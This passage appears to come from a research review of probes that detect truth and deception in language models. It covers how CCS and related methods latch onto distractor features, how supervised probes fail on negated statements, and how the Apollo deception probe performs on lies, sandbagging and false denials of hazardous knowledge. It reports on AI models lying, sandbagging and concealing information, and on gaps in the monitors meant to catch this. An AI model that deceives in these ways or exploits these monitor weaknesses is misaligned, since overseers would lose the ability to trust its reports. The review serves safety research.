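The method clearly helps with random words, and it helped on most of the five other models tested. It made no difference to the prompt-wording problem because there was no separate distractor to remove. It also depends on the averages containing no information about the right answer. Both halves of a pair share the film review's sentiment, so in principle sentiment could survive the averaging. If the algorithm grouped the positive reviews together, the "positive" text would be the true one in every pair, and normalising within the group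 would erase truth along with the distractors. Laurito and colleagues report that this doesn't seem to happen in practice but may need more investigation.

A more recent approach drops the probe and searches for labels instead. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their method internal coherence maximisation. It looks for a set of true and false labels that the model finds mutually predictable, meaning that the model can confidently guess each label after seeing all the others. The score for a set of labels is:

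score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label given the others) − (number of logical contradictions)

Here α sets the balance between the two parts. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction, for instance that two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be right. Without such rules, the search can give every example the same label, which makes the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

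Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the current labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, which helps it escape poor early guesses, but the probability of doing so shrinks as the search goes on.

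The results are much better than those of CCS. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models that Wen and colleagues fine-tuned on the labels their method found, next to the best CCS probe from any layer:

| Task | CCS | Internal coherence maximisation | Fine-tuning on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
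| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human label per example) |

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to the problem Farquhar and colleagues raised. It rules out arbitrary labels such as coin flips, which no model could predict from one another. But after enough examples, a model could also predict labels that follow political leaning or the presence of the word "Banana". Mutual predictability favours labels that express a single concept the model understands well, and truth is only one such concept.

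Their own experiments illustrate how much the method depends on prominence. They built poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model to judge which was better. The method did no better than chance. A language model can surely recognise the word "sun", but nothing made mentioning the sun the natural meaning of "better". The method has the same limit when it searches for truth and another concept fits the question more naturally.

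### Tests on more realistic data

The distractors in these experiments were mostly artificial, whereas the standard benchmarks are too clean. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual evaluation data often has no feature more prominent than truth, contains equal numbers of true and false examples, and includes only questions with a definite answer. They built datasets to remove each of these simplifications and tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models that had not been trained as assistants.

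Besides CCS and PCA, they tested "bootstrapping", in which the model labels some examples, then labels again with its earlier labels in the prompt. In earlier work this had produced labels about as accurate as those from internal coherence maximisation, with much less compute. They also tested an "easy-to-hard" probe, which is trained on labelled statements that one number is larger than another and then tested on harder material. Their setup favoured the unsupervised probes, because it used whichever sign gave the higher AUROC and the layer where CCS worked best on unmodified maths problems.

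The first tests used school-level maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers picked one of the two solutions at random and gave it a distracting feature. In the sycophancy version, they added to the prompt that a professor had given that answer. In the other versions, they added punctuation or changed the tense. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included the professor's opinion. With the added punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and with the change of tense, most stayed within 2.

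Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion causes a larger drop because it is more prominent to the model. That fits the earlier results, but a professor's opinion is also normally good evidence about a maths problem, so some of the drop could come from the model changing its own estimate of the answer. In that case, the probe would be reading the model correctly. They also found that cluster normalisation did not noticeably improve either CCS or PCA on this version of the data.

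The next experiment used data that already contained competing features. One set consists of political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions matched political leaning better than factual correctness, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the predictions of every method except combinations of many PCA directions still matched political leaning better.

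Online comments gave similar results. When the prompt was a question about whether a comment was sexually explicit, the predictions of every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. These results are more worrying than the one with the professor because political leaning is not evidence about whether a statement is true, nobody added it to make the probes fail, and the prompt contained the intended question in plain words. In an unsupervised setting, the prompt is the only way to specify what the method should look for.

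Normalisation weakens the truth signal in unbalanced training data, and should remove it entirely if every training claim has the same label. On maths problems, CCS and PCA did get clearly worse when all the training solutions were correct. But when all the solutions were incorrect, both did as well as on balanced data or better. This surprised the researchers, who do not explain it.

They also tried a task closer to real monitoring, separating safe sequences of ten computer commands from ones that download and run malware. Most such sequences would be safe in practice, so besides a balanced training set they used sets that were 99% and 100% safe. A companion post by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues reports that unsupervised methods did poorly even with the balanced set, partly because they picked up features such as length. With the 99% and 100% safe sets, only the easy-to-hard probe,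 which is not trained on these sequences, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

Even these scores may be too high, because the data contains a shortcut. A weaker model wrote at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences, while a single stronger model wrote all the malicious ones. A detector that recognised the weaker model's style would therefore appear to recognise safe behaviour.

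In the last challenge, a method had to give uncertain scores when a question had no factual answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions on topics such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and opinions something in between. To measure this, the researchers calculated what share of the total variation in scores came from the maths solutions. The share approaches 100% if the scores for opinions cluster in the middle, and is 50% if they are spread as widely as the scores for maths.

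Some methods reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions alone, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 60% on this measure of confidence. CCS had largely learned to separate maths from politics, partly because the mixture of the two was artificial. Bootstrapping's failure was more troubling. According to Canavan and colleagues, it ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. The labels were coherent and the model was confident in them, even though the political questions have no correct answer.

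### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tested two ways of improving on these results. The first was to combine many predictors, in the hope that at least one tracked truth. They took 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions and added each one to a running vote, reversing a predictor's sign if it disagreed with the vote so far on more than half of the examples. This method uses no labels, but it also gives no special weight to truth, so if most of the predictors track political leaning, the vote will too.

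The second was to add labelled examples from an easy task. One version trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard, unlabelled data plus an ordinary supervised loss for the easy data. Another combined many predictors and gave more weight to those that did well on the easy task. The unsupervised part is meant to find concepts that matter in the hard data, and the easy labels are meant to exclude the irrelevant ones. This works only if the distractor fails to predict the easy labels. Statements comparing two numbers would probably expose a probe that tracked political leaning, because such statements aren't political. They would be less useful for exposing a probe for "what most people would say", because most people can compare two numbers correctly.

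Both ideas helped in some cases. The combinations of PCA directions were the only methods to put factual correctness ahead of political leaning, but they failed in the same way as the others on the sexual content of comments. No method was reliable across all three challenges. The researchers did not test fine-tuning methods or models that deliberately interfere with the search.

### Failures that stay silent

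Canavan and colleagues could measure all these failures because they had labels to check against. Unsupervised methods are most needed for tasks where nobody has labels, and the paper's example is detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. A developer could validate a method on maths problems and then apply it to this task with no way to check whether it still tracks the right feature. If it doesn't, the developer may not find out until the method fails catastrophically.

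The usual checks would not help much in detecting that a probe tracks the wrong feature. A low loss is not evidence that it tracks truth, because by the first theorem any feature can achieve one. Agreement between methods is weak evidence, since PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes all converged on "Banana" and "Shed". Training the probe repeatedly from different starting weights can reveal a problem if the results split into two groups, as they did when the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. But when the prompt stated her opinion outright, the CCS results on Chinchilla no longer split, so the probes would have looked stable while tracking the wrong feature.

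Farquhar and colleagues propose planting known distractors as a routine check on new methods, and Canavan and colleagues recommend test data that reproduces the difficulties of the intended use. If a method learns to detect a planted word, or confuses politics with fact, its developer can see that it has failed. Passing is less informative, because developers can only plant distractors that someone has thought of.

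## Do probes trained on labelled true and false statements generalise?

The unsupervised methods tracked "Banana", Alice's opinion and political leaning because nothing in their training specified that truth was the feature to find. Labels supply that information. If half of the true statements and half of the false ones mention a banana, a probe that tracks bananas will be right only half the time, so relying on the word does not improve its accuracy in training.

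But labels only rule out features that disagree with them. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, list properties that could match the labels as well as truth does, such as being true and containing no negation, or being true and commonly believed. They think this problem is harder to fix for truth than for pictures of cows. A photographer can always find a cow on sand, but a researcher can only label statements whose truth is clear, which excludes debatable claims such as "We are morally responsible for our choices." The remaining statements are nearly all easy to check and widely believed. If the labellers share a misconception, a probe for common belief, which is a form of human simulator, will score higher than a probe for truth.

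### New topics and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained one of the first supervised truth probes. They collected 6,084 sentences on six topics, mostly by filling templates from reference tables. They made false sentences by swapping in a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their probe, a small neural network, read the activations of one layer. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed just by learning about one subject. In the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Asking OPT directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%.

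The probe did worse on sentences that OPT had written. It classified roughly 70% of these 245 sentences as true, although only about half were, and its accuracy was 60% in the layer that had worked best before. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that it was classifying any plausible sentence as true. When they used some of the new sentences to choose a much higher threshold, accuracy rose to between 65% and 71%, depending on the layer. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) retested the probe on facts that language models had generated from two collections of quiz questions, and the probe again did not generalise well.

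Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe on LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, training ten probes for each of three late layers and keeping the most accurate. They then negated some of the statements about science and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

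They ran the test twice. They trained the first set of probes only on affirmative statements about other topics. They trained the second set on those statements plus the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements from the other topic. For the test on negated science facts, for example, the added training data were the affirmative versions of those facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

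| Layer | Science, affirmative | Science, negated | Negated, extra training | Companies, affirmative | Companies, negated | Negated, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

Five of the six results without extra training are below 50%, so those probes partly reversed true and false rather than merely failing to tell them apart. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes were probably tracking some other feature that matches truth in affirmative sentences. The poor results after extra training are weaker evidence than they look, because the 550 negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data.

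CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score, even though its loss was very low. In the last layer, the probe's average score was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. Normalisation should prevent this in a linear probe, but these figures came from small neural networks, which can detect differences between the two groups of statements other than their averages. In the eighth-from-last layer, the probe did not split the statements by negation, but its accuracy was still 50%.

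### Why a probe can point the wrong way

Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest in *The Geometry of Truth* that a model may represent "close association", such as that between "Beijing" and "China". This feature would correlate with truth in affirmative sentences about cities, but with falsehood in negated ones such as "Beijing is not in China".

A two-dimensional example shows how this could reverse a probe. Each statement's horizontal position is 1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. Its vertical position is 2 if the city and country belong together and −2 if they don't. The vertical values are larger because association is the more prominent feature in this example.

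| Statement | Horizontal (truth) | Vertical (association) | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | 2 | 3 |

A simple probe trained on the first two statements points from the false one to the true one. Its score is the horizontal position plus twice the vertical position. It separates the affirmative statements perfectly, for an AUROC of 1, but scores the false negated statement above the true one, for an AUROC of 0.

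If the vertical values are k and −k instead of 2 and −2, the score of a negated statement is its truth value times (1 − k²). On negated statements, the probe is therefore reversed when k is above 1, uninformative when k is 1, and correct when k is below 1. Adding an equal number of negated statements to the training data fixes the problem for any k, because the vertical differences cancel and the probe points along the truth axis.

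In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found a plane containing two truth-related directions in models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. One direction, t_G, separates true from false statements in general. The other, t_P, also separates them, but its sign reverses when the statements are negated. They built a classifier that learns both directions from simple labelled statements. According to an online summary of the paper, it correctly classified 94% of simple statements and 95% of more realistic scenarios in which the model lied. On the same scenarios, logistic regression scored 79% and CCS 73%. A commenter asked whether t_G might itself be a mixture that would fail on, say, French text. The reply was that this was possible, and that only tests on many more kinds of data could make it unlikely.

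The balance between the two directions also changes across a model's layers. Marks and Tegmark found that in early layers of Llama 2 13B, the direction separating true from false affirmative statements was opposite to the one for negated statements. In later layers the two were at right angles, and finally they aligned. In the sketch above, this corresponds to k shrinking from well above 1 towards 0.

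Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed the change layer by layer in Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on new ones. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 from layers 4 to 10, then recovered in the middle layers. A developer who tested a layer 7 probe only on new affirmative statements would therefore have missed its failure on negated ones. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and t_G dominated in later layers. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the plane reflects a stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of how models represent truth.

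That does not explain the negation failures Levinstein and Herrmann found, because they used the last layers of a 60-layer model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute such failures to the model rather than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, separately for six topics. The probes generalised on none of the topics for Llama 2 7B, four for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five for Llama 3.1 70B, and all six for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. As a control, they gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights, and the probes' AUROC on new statements from a single topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The probes therefore relied on structure the model had learned in training.

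The trend with capability is plausible, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low threshold. They also used only one layer for each model. For Llama 3.1 8B this was around layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_P and t_G about equally strong, so some of the apparent differences between models may be due to the choice of layer.

### Plausibility and the model's own answers

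Negated statements also help test whether a probe tracks the probability of the text. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability Llama 2 70B assigned to a statement was strongly correlated with its truth for affirmative statements about cities (0.85) and Spanish vocabulary (0.95). For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. The model's likeliest continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the sentence false.

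A separate probe was trained to recognise likely text, using passages that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. It did well on statements where likelihood matched truth and worse than chance on some where the two conflicted. Probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary in the two larger Llama 2 models. Neither topic nor plausibility seems likely to explain that accuracy.

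Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses these directions. They shifted the activations for false statements by the distance between the average false statement and the average true one, then checked whether the model labelled the statements "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model became as confident as it is about true statements. After training on affirmative and negated statements about cities, the direction joining the two averages scored 0.85 in Llama 2 13B and the direction from logistic regression scored 0.33, although the two classified the test statements about equally well. So a probe's accuracy alone doesn't establish that the model uses the direction the probe found.

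Levinstein and Herrmann make the same point with a story about a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. His forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what the uncle believes. A probe's output is more likely to reflect the model's belief if the model itself uses the same information, but this test is imperfect. In the experiment with Llama 2 13B, one version of the direction for likely text scored 0.70, despite being a poor guide to truth overall. Marks and Tegmark suspect this happened because likelihood and truth are strongly correlated in the Spanish test statements. They also acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from common belief.

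*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* uses 12 datasets and "quirky" models that err when "Bob" appears in the prompt to test whether a probe merely follows what the model is about to say. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between contexts where the model was truthful and contexts where it wasn't. If the AUROC were 1.0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, recovering 89% of the gap would mean reaching about 0.95.

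The recovery was 75% on questions harder than those used for training. This test is closer to the real problem, since people can label easy questions and want a probe for hard ones. However, the harder questions had known answers, a fixed cue triggered the errors, and the models had not been trained to conceal what they knew.

### One truth direction or many?

These results suggest that a probe can generalise from one kind of simple statement to another, but evidence from question-answering tasks is less encouraging. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven datasets that ranged from trivia and biology to school-level maths. The probes transferred between similar trivia datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) had found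 the same pattern across question-answering datasets in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*.

To explain the failures, Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5. When they restricted each probe to a few of the model's activations, most pairs shared less than 15% of the selected activations. They conclude that truthfulness looks different in each task.

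"Orthogonal" overstates this a little. Two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so a similarity of 0.3 would still indicate a good deal of shared structure. Azizian and colleagues' labels also measure something different from the labels in the experiments on simple statements. If a model confidently gives a wrong answer that it believes, a perfect belief probe should classify the answer as true, but Azizian and colleagues label it incorrect. Their probes have to predict mistakes, perhaps from signs of uncertainty, and uncertainty about arithmetic could plausibly look different from uncertainty about trivia.

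In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on five kinds of statement, whose truth depended on definitions, empirical facts, logic, the content of a work of fiction, or ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes scored an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the kind they had trained on, and transferred well to the other kinds. This is evidence for a fairly general truth direction, but Gemini 3 Pro wrote four of the five sets of statements, so those sets may share quirks of style.

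The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two further datasets. In the first, the model answered science and maths questions, then saw each question again with a message from a user who claimed expertise and suggested an answer. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. In the second, called "expectation-inverted", the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues labelled the true ones as lies.

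It's debatable whether either result is a failure to detect lies. A model that defers to someone with a doctorate may really have changed its estimate, as with the professor's opinion in the unsupervised experiments. A true statement that the model believes is not a lie, whatever the user expects. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth should score close to 0 on the inverted dataset, and one that tracked the user's expectations should score close to 1. A score near 0.5 suggests the probes tracked neither consistently.

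A single linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general directions exist even where probes trained on one dataset fail on another. After removing the directions shared by several datasets, they also found directions that worked on one dataset but were close to chance on the others. They hypothesise that models contain both kinds, along with directions that cover some domains but not others.

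They also argue that cosine similarity is a poor way to compare probes, because the activations vary mostly along fewer than 100 of their 8,192 dimensions. Suppose one probe has weights of 1 and 3, another has weights of 1 and −3, and the second activation hardly changes. The cosine is −0.8, which makes the probes look nearly opposite, yet they classify statements in almost the same way. Weighting each dimension by how much the test data varies along it corrects this. The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

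That 98% is less remarkable than it seems because the weighted similarity is mathematically the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so any probe that correlates strongly with it must also do well. The measure also requires a probe trained on labelled data from the new domain, so a developer can't use it to predict performance in a domain without labels.

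Poulis and colleagues found other limits in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement turned the truth direction almost at right angles to the original one. Harder tasks were also a problem. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 when the list grew to five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore held usable information that the first probe missed. (The longer lists also make longer sentences, so difficulty may not be the only cause.)

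### What failed transfer does and does not show

A probe can fail to transfer even when a general truth direction exists. In the sketch with Paris, the horizontal axis classifies all four statements correctly, yet a probe trained on affirmative statements gets every negated one wrong. Failed transfer shows only that the training data did not lead to a general direction.

The success of joint training doesn't establish that a model has a shared representation of truth either. Suppose truth about geography, chemistry and history lies along three perpendicular axes. A probe that adds the first two axes together will classify both geography and chemistry perfectly, so it looks general, but it will give every history statement a score of 0. Azizian and colleagues found something like this. Their probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as one made by adding up the weights of the seven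 separate probes. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may also be sums of specific ones. When they shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along the general direction, the model became slightly worse at preferring correct answers to factual questions, whereas shifting them along most of the specific directions helped.

Now suppose each subject has its own axis, but all subjects also share one. A probe trained only on geography may put most of its weight on the geography axis, so it transfers poorly. As the researcher adds subjects, the weight on each subject's own axis shrinks while the weight on the shared axis stays the same, so the probe should get better at subjects it wasn't trained on.

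Both pictures predict that joint training will work on the domains it includes, and they differ only on domains left out of training. Ying and colleagues trained their all-domain probe on examples from every domain in its test, so its results cannot distinguish the two pictures. Azizian and colleagues left out one dataset at a time, and performance dropped substantially even after training on the other six. According to Ying and colleagues, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on outside data, but training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer to new tasks. So there is probably some shared structure, at least for questions of fact, and six datasets may be too few to find it.

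### The domain without labels

A safety case usually depends on how well a probe works in a domain it was not trained on. For example, a developer might want to know whether a model is telling the truth about its own goals, but cannot collect labelled examples without already having a way to tell. A direction that can only be found with labels from every domain is of little use here, even if it exists. If the developer trained a probe on every labelled domain available and it scored very well on all of them, they still could not tell from those scores whether it had found one shared direction or a sum of separate ones.

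A developer who had tested only the five kinds of statement would have seen scores above 0.95 and good transfer between them, with no warning that the same probes would perform close to chance on sycophantic answers, given when a user pushes for a particular answer. Further training of the model can also weaken generalisation. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement (all but ethics) reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.62 in the version trained as an assistant. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data possible, but warn that even this can never be guaranteed to cover every kind of deception.

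Truth labels have another limit that more varied training data would not remove. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open-source models and found that some reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. This is one reason to train probes on examples of dishonest behaviour instead, although those examples also have to be obtained.

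## Do deception probes work on kinds of lie they were not trained on?

The easiest way to get examples of dishonest behaviour is to ask a model for them. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, which introduced the Apollo probe. They trained it on one-sentence facts that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, then tested it on more elaborate deception, such as concealing insider trading.

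### How the Apollo probe works

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how a deception probe is trained. The researcher takes a list of short factual statements and inserts each one as the model's reply to two different instructions, so the model writes nothing itself. One instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researcher records the activations at one layer and trains a logistic regression on them to tell which instruction preceded the statement.

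The researcher also discards the last five tokens of each statement. A statement about the largest mammal might be cut to "The blue whale is the", which could still end truthfully or falsely. This is meant to stop the probe from learning whether the statement is true, so that it has to learn what difference the instruction makes. Cooney and colleagues train their probe on only the last five of the remaining tokens, while Natarajan and colleagues use all the remaining tokens. The choice of tokens probably matters little, since it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in performance when Natarajan and colleagues compared several options.

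The probe scores a real answer by averaging its scores for every token except those in any written reasoning. The threshold is the score at which it flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests from a dataset called Alpaca.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on Llama 3.3 70B. The tests included insider trading, role-play scenarios and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test of ability). The AUROC was above 0.96, and the probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate.

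They warned, according to Cooney and colleagues, that the threshold was highly unstable, and that a small change such as reading a different layer could greatly change the share of lies caught. The probe also sometimes flagged completely honest answers. Natarajan and colleagues found that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, so it may partly track the difference between inventing something and reporting a fact.

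### The corrected threshold

When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could match the reported performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code pooled the tokens from all the ordinary answers and set the threshold at the score that 1% of *tokens* exceed, instead of first averaging the scores within each answer. When they corrected this, the share of role-play lies caught fell from 96% to 73.2%.

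A small example shows how the two thresholds can differ. Suppose the researcher calibrates the probe on 100 ordinary answers:

- 95 are long, with 200 tokens each. In each of them, 196 tokens score 0.1 and four score 0.3, so the average is about 0.10.
- Five are short, with 10 tokens each. Their averages are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and every token scores the same as its answer's average.

The short answers contribute only 50 of the 19,050 tokens, or about 0.3%. The top 1% of tokens therefore includes many of the 0.3s from the long answers, and the pooled threshold is 0.3. But the short answers make up 5% of the *answers*, and all five average more than 0.3. To flag only one answer in 100, the threshold has to be 0.7. Now suppose the probe also scores four lies, which average 0.35, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9:

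| Calibrated on | Threshold | Ordinary answers flagged | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled tokens | 0.3 | 5 of 100 | 4 of 4 |
| Whole answers | 0.7 | 1 of 100 | 2 of 4 |

Calibrating on whole answers would often give a lower threshold and catch more lies, because averages usually vary less than individual tokens. Here the correction reduced the number of lies caught, so the proper threshold must have been higher, and the original one must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, but it lowers the share of lies caught, which matters more for a safety case.

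Even with the proper threshold, the probe worked on a wide range of prompted lies. Cooney and colleagues gave models trivia questions with 64 different prompts that encouraged lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Across 31 models, the probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.84, and it tended to do better on more capable models. (They had chosen the layer and type of classifier using similar lies, with different prompts and questions, so this kind of lie was not completely new.)

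The Apollo probe did much worse when the lie was about something other than trivia. In one test, a prompt told Qwen 3.5 27B the user's gender and instructed it to use this information where relevant, but to deny knowing it if asked. The Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.68. Cooney and colleagues' own probe, which reads the model's reply when asked whether it lied, had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The model lied because of its prompt in both tests, so the subject of the lie, or the way the model tells it, seems to make a large difference.

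### Results by kind of lie

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to measure such differences. It sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about, such as the outside world or the model itself. Apollo-style probes and an earlier text-based detector both performed close to chance in many of its settings.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (*Beyond Liars' Bench*, 2026) tested a range of probes on four of these settings with Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. Their training data combined examples in the benchmark's style with 1,000 from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The table shows the AUROC of a plain logistic regression probe at two depths in the model. For comparison, the last column gives the result for a probe trained on half of the answers in the same setting and tested on the other half. That probe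 reads the deeper layer after a question about whether the answer was deceptive.

| Setting | What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Its own identity, such as whether it is human, because a prompt tells it to | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | Whether it knows the user's gender, which it learned in fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
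| Harm-pressure choice | The answer to a multiple-choice question on biology or cybersecurity, when the context is harmful | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The scores in the last row are strongly reversed. According to Moustafa and colleagues, the original benchmark's results for Llama 3.3 70B were similar, with an AUROC of 0.12 for one probe. They conclude that models represent direct fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler explanation may be that the probes learned to detect misbehaviour in general. Here the lie is to claim ignorance of something dangerous, which resembles good behaviour, and the honest answer is to admit knowing it, so such a probe would give the honest answer the higher score.

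The high figures in the last column show that the activations differ between lies and honest answers, but not necessarily because the model represents the lies as lies. In the knowledge-report setting, a probe could do well just by distinguishing "I don't know" from "I know".

The labels for the harm-pressure choice setting are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues checked the benchmark's answers from Llama 3.3 70B with a model that doesn't refuse harmful questions. Its labels differed from the benchmark's for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. Random labelling errors pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so they might explain why even training on the same setting gave only 0.82, but they would not explain the 0.31, which is below 0.5.

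Moustafa and colleagues found that neither more flexible probes nor more varied training data helped much. When they added only fabrications, only exaggerations, only omissions or a mixture to the training data, the best choice depended on the setting and the depth, and the mixture was never the best.

### Aiming a probe at one kind of deception

If no single probe works everywhere, developers could train a separate one for each kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues tried this by writing pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion and concealment, and leaving the rest of the Apollo recipe unchanged. For concealment, the dishonest instruction is for the model to hide how it knows things or leave out relevant context. Focusing on the instructions made sense because, in a comparison of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation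 in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer and 2.5% for the choice of training facts.

With the original instructions, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets of answers from Gemma 2 9B. The best single replacement for those instructions, chosen using separate examples, reached 0.721. Picking the best of the specialised probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

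The last figure is optimistic because they used the test labels to pick each winner. To see how much of the gain was luck, they split each dataset in two, picked the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. That probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, where chance would give about three. That test was fairly easy, though, because the prompts asked for the same behaviour as the training instructions in different words.

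An example from Natarajan and colleagues suggests why the original probe does badly on some data. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions to state the opposite of the facts did not. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the original probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This resembles the confusion between honesty and obedience that von Klinski and colleagues found in other probes. On the set of lies about known facts, which includes such cases, the original probe's AUROC was 0.374 and the best specialised probe's was 0.697.

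The probes did similarly poorly on sandbagging, scoring 0.518 with the original instructions and 0.657 with the best specialised ones. The same method had scored above 0.96 on sandbagging with Llama 3.3 70B, so success on one model is weak evidence of success on another. Yet probes trained directly on each of the ten datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of them.

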